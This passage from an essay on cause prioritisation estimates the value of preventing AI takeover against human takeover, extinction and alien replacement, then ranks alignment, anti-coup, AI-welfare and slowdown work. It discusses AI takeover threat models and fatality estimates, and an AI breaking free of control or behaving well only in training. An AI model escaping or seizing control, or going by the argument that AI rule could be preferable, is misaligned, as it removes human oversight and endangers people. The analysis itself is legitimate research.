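| Unknown ways to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
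| Unknown ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Human empathy should make experiments less cruel. But humans want many more things that require minds than a paperclip maximizer would. These include games, stories and simulated worlds, some of which would contain terrible experiences. A finished paperclip needs no further computing, and the factories might run on simple, repetitive processes with very few conscious supervisors, so the maximizer could leave most of its territory without any experience.

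The difference between the totals is smaller than most of the individual guesses. If the last entry were +70 instead of +50, human control would score slightly better. If the escaped AI wanted to minimise something, such as the amount of cancer, it would have reason to shrink the universe. Tomasik suggests that its −100 might then become +50, which would raise its total to −60. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would cause less suffering than uncontrolled AI, and that the debate has reached no clear consensus.

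The table, like Tomasik's estimate for settling space, leaves out happiness. The human desire to create many minds makes a human future dangerous, but it would also create a great deal of friendship and joy. An optimist could therefore accept every number in the table and still strongly prefer human control.

The table also leaves out near misses, in which an AI almost shares our values. In Tomasik's example, such an AI creates vast numbers of simulated humans but leaves out details to save computing power, which gives them severe mental disorders.

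In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor is more hopeful about alignment. He argues that, on views that mainly aim to prevent bad things, reducing extinction risk is unlikely to be good but alignment work probably is, especially with precautions against the worst failures. Greaves and MacAskill drew a similar distinction. Gloor thinks a nearly ideal future across many galaxies is about 40 times less likely than settlement that produces much less happiness, so his case for alignment work doesn't assume that human control would go wonderfully.

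### If a person took over instead

The alternative to AI takeover may be a human takeover rather than a free society. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse.

The argument compares how humans and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. AI companies try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch a system far more closely than anyone can watch a child. Davidson thought the AI systems of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

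But the people or AI systems that take over won't be average ones. Suppose we score the values of humans and AI systems out of 100. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. AI scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, because we know much less about what values AI systems will have. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the humans who did so would score about 26 on average and the AI systems about 14. An AI takeover would then tend to be worse than a human one, even though AI systems have better values on average.

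Davidson answers that whether an agent seizes power depends more on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom than on what it wants for the far future. An AI could break free because its makers failed to teach it to accept control, even if they succeeded in making it care about people. In the example, the averages would stay at 60 and 50 if seizing power had nothing to do with the scores. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two cases, since a training process that failed at one task probably did worse at the other.

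Human usurpers are also unusually likely to be cruel, as DiGiovanni warned, whereas few AI systems would have any reason to enjoy cruelty or want revenge. Davidson also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats and dangerous technology, though a ruler who took AI advice might avoid them. However, a dictator who already has everything may have less reason to mistreat people.

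Davidson's main worry about the argument is that future AI systems will learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success and not kindness. They might come to care about clear plans and efficient use of resources, and then fill the universe with something worthless. Companies could reduce this danger by training coding AIs in simulated workplaces, where the AIs get feedback on how they treat colleagues and customers.

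The point about cruelty is the most persuasive, and it matters most to people who fear the worst futures. The claim that AI takeover would be better on average is weaker, because it assumes that an AI's good behaviour in training shows what it would do with absolute power. Still, the value of preventing AI takeover depends on who would hold power instead, because obedient AI also makes human coups easier.

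### What would happen to living people

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people in expectation.

By default, the AI's industry would make Earth uninhabitable as it expanded, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore spare them. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that it would have some motive to do so, either from its training or because aliens or other distant parties might reward it. He also gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because several AI systems were racing each other. That leaves about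 a 70% chance of a sufficient motive.

After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds 4% for an AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% for the struggle to gain and keep control. In the roughly 75% of takeovers that humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed.

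A commenter gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about humans even a little. In this view, alignment good enough to make an AI really care about humans would also have kept it from taking over. If so, most takeovers would kill nearly everyone. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that humans would passively let industrial growth kill them, and he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

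Greenblatt thinks these numbers should rarely change anyone's priorities, because humans would lose control of the future either way. But the numbers matter for people alive today, since a 50% death toll means four billion deaths. They also matter to anyone with an easygoing moral view, who might think much of the future's value would survive if humanity lived freely and happily on Earth while AI took the rest of space.

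### If others would use the space

Extinction is less of a loss if other civilisations would replace humanity, as the guesses from Forethought showed. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Maxime Riché estimates that if humanity never settled space, they would eventually use about 84% of the resources humanity would have used. A more cautious model gives 64%.

Both figures depend on which theory of rational choice one accepts. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for, including the decisions of exact copies of you on distant planets. Such copies may well exist if the universe is large enough.

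If you count only your own effects, your choices matter most in universes where humanity has a huge region to itself and where nobody would replace us. If you also count the effects of your copies, more of your influence lies in universes where civilisations are common, because those contain more copies of you. Other civilisations would then take most of the space we left. Riché accepts that the claim mostly fails under causal decision theory.

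The series that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* also claims that other civilisations would create about as much value from the same resources as we would. Riché uses a figure of 90% for this. Multiplying this by 84% gives about 75%, so only about a quarter of the value of humanity's future would be lost if we never settled space. The "existence neutrality hypothesis" is Riché's name for the idea that little would be lost.

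The 90% figure is based largely on how little we know about how good our own future will be, which leaves us few grounds for expecting aliens to do much better or worse. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't account for people alive today being able to influence humanity's future and not that of aliens. It also won't persuade anyone who agrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz that good values depend partly on human culture.

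*Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* draws a similar conclusion for the case where we discover aliens nearby. Most of what humanity gained by expanding would then come at the expense of another civilisation. Without such a discovery, the argument depends on models of how common aliens are.

Another civilisation could replace ours more easily after human extinction than after an AI takeover. Extinction would leave resources available to others, including any new species that builds a civilisation on Earth during the one to two billion years the planet may remain habitable. An AI that spread through space would take those resources first. If it did nothing worthwhile with them, the outcome would be worse than human extinction alone.

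### What preventing a takeover is worth

Suppose Bashir values a future under human control at 10 and total extinction at 0, and is unsure how to value a future under AI control. The table shows what he gains if the probability of AI takeover falls by one percentage point. The last column assumes that after total extinction on Earth, other civilizations would settle the region and create 7.5 units of value there.

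| Value of an AI-run future | Human control instead | Total extinction instead, and the region stays empty | Total extinction instead, and others settle the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.075 |
| 2.5 (Christiano's guess) | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.05 |
| 5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| −5 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.125 |
| −10 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.175 |

If a human-run future is worth 10, raising the value of an AI-run future from 0 to 5 halves the benefit of preventing takeover, and lowering it from 0 to −10 doubles the benefit. Replacement by aliens doesn't change the second column, because humans or AIs from Earth occupy the region whether or not there is a takeover.

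Bashir can average over his uncertainty. Suppose he gives a 60% chance that an AI-run future is worth 0, a 30% chance that it is worth 5 and a 10% chance that it is worth −15. The average is 0, because the 10% chance of a terrible outcome offsets the 30% chance of a decent one. He should therefore value preventing takeover as if an AI-run future were certain to be worth 0.

His gain from preventing an AI takeover also depends on who would be in charge instead. In the earlier example, he valued a future under a small ruling group at 2. If half of the probability he shifts away from AI takeover goes to such a group, the alternative to takeover is worth 6 on average instead of 10. His gain per percentage point of takeover risk removed then falls to 0.06 if an AI-run future is worth 0, and to 0.01 if it is worth 5.

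For Carla, who values a human-run future at −10, preventing takeover could be good or bad, depending on what an AI-run future would be like. If an AI-run future would be worth −20, each percentage point reduction in takeover risk raises expected value by 0.10. If it would contain no experience, and so be worth 0, each point lowers expected value by 0.10. If it would be as bad relative to a human-run future as in Tomasik's table, it would be worth about −9.2, and each point would lower expected value by less than 0.01.

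## How the estimate changes the ranking of AI work

Someone choosing a career or making a grant has to compare preventing an AI takeover with other work on AI, such as preventing coups and protecting digital minds. One model can cover all of these if it divides the futures in which humanity survives into three kinds.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and not surviving is worth 0. If humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a great future worth 100, an 85% chance of a mediocre one worth 10, and a 5% chance of a terrible one worth −100. The expected value if humanity survives is 10 + 8.5 − 5 = 13.5, slightly above Bashir's estimate, and the overall expected value of the future is 0.8 × 13.5 = 10.8.

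### What one percentage point is worth

A project could move one percentage point of probability in three ways.

- From no survival to survival, which gains 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135.
- From mediocre to great, if humanity survives, which gains 0.8 × 0.01 × 90 = 0.72.
- From terrible to mediocre, if humanity survives, which gains 0.8 × 0.01 × 110 = 0.88.

The survival gain is the smallest because raising the chance of survival by a point only makes the average surviving future more likely, and that future is usually mediocre and occasionally terrible. The gap is even wider for complete solutions. Making every surviving future great would gain 69.2, about 26 times the 2.7 from removing all risk to survival. This ratio is not far from the 36 in Forethought's example.

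Survival ranks higher for optimists. Suppose the chance of a terrible future stays at 5% and great futures become more likely at the expense of mediocre ones. Once the chance of a great future is above 75%, adding a percentage point to the chance of survival is worth more than moving a point from mediocre to great. Above about 93%, it is also worth more than moving a point from terrible to mediocre. Anna, who is sure the future will be great, therefore puts survival first. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed does too, because improving the future is worth little if nobody is likely to reach it. With Bashir's mix of futures, survival comes first when the chance of surviving is below about 12%.

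The suffering weight changes the ranking in the other direction. In the table, it multiplies only the −100 of the terrible futures.

| Suffering weight | Value given survival | One more point of survival | One point from mediocre to great | One point from terrible to mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | +0.135 | +0.72 | +0.88 |
| 2 | 8.5 | +0.085 | +0.72 | +1.68 |
| 3.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.72 | +3.04 |
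| 5.7 | −10 | −0.10 | +0.72 | +4.64 |
| 10 | −31.5 | −0.315 | +0.72 | +8.08 |

Carla could accept all of Bashir's probabilities and still reach her estimate of −10 if she gave suffering a weight of 5.7. At any weight above 3.7, a higher chance of survival lowers the expected value of the future, but the other two changes still raise it.

The last two columns depend only on the chance of survival and the gap in value between the two futures, not on how likely each kind of future is. This helps Dina a little, since she can't put a number on the value of the future given survival but can agree that a mediocre future is better than a terrible one.

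### What a point costs

The best use of money also depends on what each point costs. *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism* gives the rule. Survival work does more good than work on improving the future if

Δp × V(survival) > p × ΔV(survival)

where Δp is the survival probability that one more unit of effort would add, and ΔV(survival) is what the same effort would add to the value given survival.

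With the figures above and equal weights, survival work ranks first if a point of survival is more than about 6.5 times cheaper than a point moved from terrible to mediocre, and more than about 5.3 times cheaper than a point moved from mediocre to great. For example, if moving a point from terrible to mediocre costs $100 million, a point of survival has to cost less than about $15 million. With a suffering weight of two, a point of survival has to be 20 times cheaper than a point moved from terrible to mediocre, and with a weight of three, 71 times cheaper. Above a weight of 3.7, survival work would do harm even if it were free.

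Comparing the two risks per percentage point may be misleading, because one point is a fifth of the risk of a terrible future but only a twentieth of the risk to survival. If the same effort could remove a tenth of either risk, it would either raise the chance of survival by two points, worth 0.27, or lower the chance of a terrible future by half a point, worth 0.44. Preventing terrible futures would then be worth 1.6 times as much as improving survival, rather than 6.5 times, and a fairly small difference in difficulty could reverse the ranking.

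In *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025), David Manheim argues that improving the long-term future is much harder than preventing extinction. Researchers know the most plausible causes of extinction and have at least some ways to reduce the risk, including not creating the dangers in the first place. The futures humanity might survive into are endlessly varied, and hardly anyone has explored them. There is little evidence about what guides a civilisation over centuries. Manheim thinks most attempts to guide one would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and nobody knows which of those futures are likelier.

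Nick Laing replied that the abolition of slavery, votes for women, the ban on poison gas and free HIV treatment all made the future better, and that the people behind them did this by changing laws and customs in their own time. He wanted altruists to do more of this, and agreed with Manheim that it is hard to see how else anyone could influence the far future. Manheim mostly accepted the examples, though he thought Laing overstated the role of protest.

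Tyler John argued that AI makes the far future easier to influence. If people can build very powerful AI agents whose goals are well understood and stay fixed, whoever chooses those goals can predict much of what follows. Derek Shiller argued more generally that past efforts to shape the far future faded because people change unpredictably and outside events interfere, but that better technology may let us design institutions that keep themselves going. Manheim answered that understanding the goals of powerful agents is the purpose of alignment research, and that most people would consider that research closer to survival work. He added that with today's knowledge, giving such agents simple goals would guarantee a terrible outcome.

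Maxime Riché objected that Manheim compared two overlapping groups of projects. Longtermists who want to improve the future often have alignment and AI governance in mind, and these are also among the main ways to prevent extinction. A project is equally tractable whether it is labeled as improving the future or preventing extinction. Manheim said he had not divided the projects that way.

Manheim's doubt is convincing for efforts to make civilisation wiser or kinder in general, but much weaker for preventing specific disasters. A coup by people with sole access to advanced AI would involve particular people, computers and decisions, so others can look for ways to stop it, much as they do for an engineered pandemic. The doubt also affects survival work more than he acknowledges. If nobody can foresee how a surviving civilisation will develop, it is hard to be confident that its value will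 be positive.

In the model, whether a project to improve the future is worth as much as survival work depends on how often it backfires. Suppose a project moves one point from mediocre to great when it works and one point from great to mediocre when it backfires. It matches a point of survival if it works about 59% of the time, because 0.72 × (0.594 − 0.406) = 0.135. For a project that moves a point between terrible and mediocre, about 58% is enough. These figures assume equal costs and survival work that never backfires. Few people working on the far future could show that they are right more than half the time.

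### Five kinds of AI work

The next table applies the model to real projects. AI takeover counts as a failure to survive, with a value of 0 for now. The table also assumes that a small group seizing power would lead to a 20% chance of a terrible future and an 80% chance of a mediocre one. It shows the gain per percentage point moved for three people. Anna expects only great futures, Bashir holds the forecast above with equal weights, and Carla holds the same forecast with a suffering weight of 5.7.

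| Work | What it changes | Anna | Bashir | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Humans keep control instead of losing it to AI | +1.00 | +0.135 | −0.10 |
| Preventing power grabs | The usual mix of futures replaces rule by a small group | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.77 |
| AI welfare | Terrible futures become mediocre | +0.88 | +0.88 | +4.64 |
| Reducing conflict between AI systems | Terrible futures become mediocre | +0.88 | +0.88 | +4.64 |
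| Slowing development | More time for all of these | Depends on how people use the time | Depends on how people use the time | Depends on how people use the time |

Anna sees no terrible futures to prevent, so her figures for AI welfare and conflict matter only if she is wrong.

Alignment ranks first for Anna and is worth doing for Bashir. Carla's figure again turns positive if she expects an AI-run future to be worse than −10. Suppose an alignment project adds one point to the chance of survival but also makes obedient AI available to would-be dictators. For Bashir, the project does more harm than good if this side effect shifts more than about 0.15 points of probability from mediocre futures to terrible ones. That is a good reason to combine alignment research with safeguards against misuse, though it doesn't count against alignment research in general.

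Preventing power grabs is the only work in the table that aims at a particular disaster and gains a substantial amount for all three people. It also helps to keep values open to change, but it has its own risks. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* warns that tools for detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems could also help a government control how companies train them. The request also favours building large amounts of computing power in allied democracies, so that no single country holds most of it. This could make a monopoly on AI less likely, but the added computing power could also speed up AI development, which somebody mainly worried about AI takeover might not want.

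The case for AI welfare depends on whether computers can feel. Someone who is sure they can't would count many of the terrible futures as mediocre. If they counted all of them that way, the value given survival would rise from 13.5 to 19, welfare work would gain nothing, and each percentage point of survival probability would be worth 0.19. Longview Philanthropy, in its *Request for Proposals* on digital minds, says there is no reliable way to tell whether an AI system is sentient. It warns that sympathy for AI could block steps that reduce other risks, but also that people might dismiss real evidence about what happens inside AI systems. Both dangers are reasons to prefer research and modest precautions to permanent rights. Anthropic, for example, already lets some of its models leave conversations, and Longview wants to know more about the costs and benefits of such measures.

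Reducing conflict between AI systems is worth as much per point as AI welfare, but there are probably fewer points to gain, since threats between AI systems are only one of several possible causes of a terrible future. Hardly anyone would oppose it in principle. Carla might put it first, while Anna would want evidence that such conflicts are likely before moving money away from alignment.

Slowing development is hardest to rank because, on Bostrom's argument, a few years' delay in itself hardly changes the value of a very long future, so the benefit has to come from what people do with the time. Anna gains most if they use it to solve alignment, and Carla if they use it to agree on rules for digital minds. A slowdown in only one company or country could give the lead to someone less careful, so a coordinated slowdown is much easier to defend than a unilateral one.

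Preventing power grabs therefore comes closest to being a priority under every view that gives a ranking. Reducing conflict between AI systems also helps under all of these views, but it is urgent only for people who think terrible futures are fairly likely or who give suffering a high weight. The case for alignment also depends on beliefs about AI-run futures, the case for slowing development on beliefs about how people would use the delay, and the case for AI welfare on beliefs about digital minds. DiGiovanni would not accept even the conclusion about power grabs, because a real project to prevent them might also change the chance of extinction in ways that nobody can foresee.

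### Does a better future make extinction worse?

People could agree with this arithmetic without acting on it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether beliefs about the future affect how bad people think extinction would be. Their main samples had 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and students at Oxford.

The main experiments used a thought experiment from Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. Those who did then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Participants who chose the second thought extinction was uniquely bad, because only extinction removes humanity's whole future.

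Some participants saw other versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, unless everyone died, humanity would go on to a very long future that was better than today "in every conceivable way" and had no war, crime or depression.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
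|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Promise of a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table shows, among those who gave the expected ranking, the share who then judged extinction uniquely bad. The sterility result was not statistically significant among Americans. The last column comes from a separate study of 71 people who called existential risk their most important cause.

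Comparing the last two rows best measures the effect of quality, because both versions drew attention to the long-term future but only one promised that it would be good. The promise added about 26 percentage points in Britain and 27 in the United States, a large effect for a few sentences.

No version of the experiments described a mediocre or miserable future, so they can't show whether being told to expect one makes people care less about survival. An earlier study of 183 Americans hints that it might. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51. Beliefs about the future would then account for about a quarter of the variation in their views of extinction. But the influence could also run the other way, because people who are horrified by extinction may want to believe that the future is worth saving.

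Participants in this study also rated how good they expected the future to be, a question missing from the large surveys of AI researchers. They rated it against the present, however, rather than against an empty universe. Their average answer was about 4.5 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), so they expected the future to be roughly as good as today. Someone who thinks today's world is bad for animals could give that answer and still believe that extinction would be better.

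Judgements about how bad extinction would be may also be a poor guide to spending. The same 183 people tended to say that work against extinction deserved funding more than education, health care and social security did, with an average of 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Probably very few of them would vote for such a budget. The experiments show that expectations about the future affect moral judgements, but give little evidence that these expectations affect what people do.

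Most people who work on existential risk thought extinction uniquely bad even without a promise of utopia. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may motivate people to enter the field. If so, the field attracts people who expect a good future or think a long future is valuable, and it probably has few pessimists like Carla.

### What AI safety leaders want more of

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how the community should change its use of resources. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Work on better futures scored +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

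This looks like the ranking that Bashir's figures support, which puts work on power grabs and better futures ahead of more work on survival. But the survey had no question about how good respondents expected the future to be, so it can't show that such beliefs produced their answers. The average of −0.14 is also sensitive to small changes, since it would have been zero if eight of the 59 respondents had each answered one step higher.

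Respondents' preferences seem to have depended partly on when they expected artificial general intelligence. Those who gave an even chance of it arriving by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later wanted less and accounted for almost all of the negative result. One respondent answered mainly according to which issues seemed most neglected, so a preference for more work on power grabs could reflect how few people work on them yet rather than a view about the value of the future.

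A commenter criticised both the survey's sample and its question. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had recommended memos by prominent attendees that argued for more work on human takeover, which the survey then found support for. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter pointed out that several groups with different views, such as campaigners for a pause and academic AI researchers, had their own leading thinkers, who might not have attended.

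The wording is a bigger problem for the ranking. Some respondents may have assumed that total resources could grow, and chosen "more" for every area they thought important. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, which would make misaligned AI an obvious area to cut because it already gets so much. They could choose "less" for it and still think it should remain the largest area.

Respondents also estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, close to the 20% in the model, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. At 95%, with the same mix of surviving futures, a point of survival is still worth 0.135, while moving a point from mediocre to great is worth only 0.045 and moving one from terrible to mediocre 0.055. The most worried respondents could therefore have good reason to put survival first even if they expected no better a future than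 Bashir does.

Some respondents doubted that disempowerment would be very bad. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. Two people could therefore report the same risk but disagree about how much value would be lost.

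### A debate about the choice itself

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate in which users voted on whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by making futures without extinction more valuable. *Best of*, the forum's wrap-up post, shows the final vote as an image without listing the totals. The voters' comments are more useful because they explain what the votes meant.

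Several commenters in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) separated importance from tractability. One thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another agreed with the statement mostly because of a "dim view" of what anyone could do to improve the future. A third thought extinction was one of the very few things with lasting effects. They could all accept Bashir's estimate and still work on survival, because they disagree with him about tractability.

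Others based their vote on the value of the future. John Salter expected the far future to be bad on average, so he thought reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Charlie Harrison feared that people might treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals. The user zdgroff expected the future to be good but was not very confident, and thought improving it was more robustly worthwhile than reducing extinction risk and not much harder. David Mathers had "no idea" which was better. DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer for someone who cares about everyone impartially.

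Participants disagreed as much about the definition of extinction as about values. The organisers meant total extinction, so an AI takeover that killed every human would count as survival because the AI would remain. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted this definition and classed nearly all work on AI risk as improving the future. William Kiely thought it went against common sense, deliberately ignored it, and voted for reducing extinction. Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a world run by unconscious AI would count as extinct. Cotton-Barratt objected that this built a moral judgement into the question and left unclear how to classify an AI with only a little moral value. Even an exact count of the votes would therefore not separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the definition.

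*jackva's quick takes* argued that the question wasn't worth debating in public, because few projects fall predictably on one side and talk of trading extinction risk against other goals alienates people. The first point is partly right, since alignment can fall on either side depending on how it is defined. But preventing power grabs and protecting digital minds do rather little for survival in the narrow sense, and people deciding how much to spend on them need to know how much the quality of the future matters.

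### Where the money has gone

Funders have since put more money into both sides. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety, increased its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter says that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, and that the field was mainly short of money and talent. This argument is about tractability, so it would apply equally whether the future was worth 13.5 or 100, as long as it was worth saving.

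Coefficient Giving also says that it diversifies its funding and supports work that seems good "across many different futures". On the model above, this is a sensible policy for a funder that doesn't know whether Anna or Bashir is right. It is less reassuring to Carla, who doesn't share their view that survival is good.

Longview Philanthropy has moved towards the newer priorities. Its 2026 funding call on power concentration covered twelve areas, including secret loyalties, AI systems that follow the law and the misuse of autonomous weapons, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. Longview gave three reasons for the call: a small group could gain lasting control, this might happen soon, and few people were working to prevent it. A funder could accept all three without estimating the value of the future, but it would need to believe that rule by a small group would be worse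 than the alternative.

The clearest link between a stated belief and a grant programme is in work on digital minds. During the 2025 debate, zdgroff, who had doubts about the future, suggested research and political design for digital minds as practical ways to improve it. Two months later, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced a programme that Longview was running with two other funders. The debate probably didn't cause the decision, since zdgroff had thought the area overlooked for years, according to the announcement. But the funding did go to an area that matched zdgroff's doubts.

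Longview Philanthropy followed this with a larger call in 2026, offering fellowships and typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million. It also invited research on how AI agents interact with each other, but mainly to learn how these interactions might affect the agents' welfare. It did not list threats or failed bargaining between AI systems as a priority, though Carla might put that problem first.
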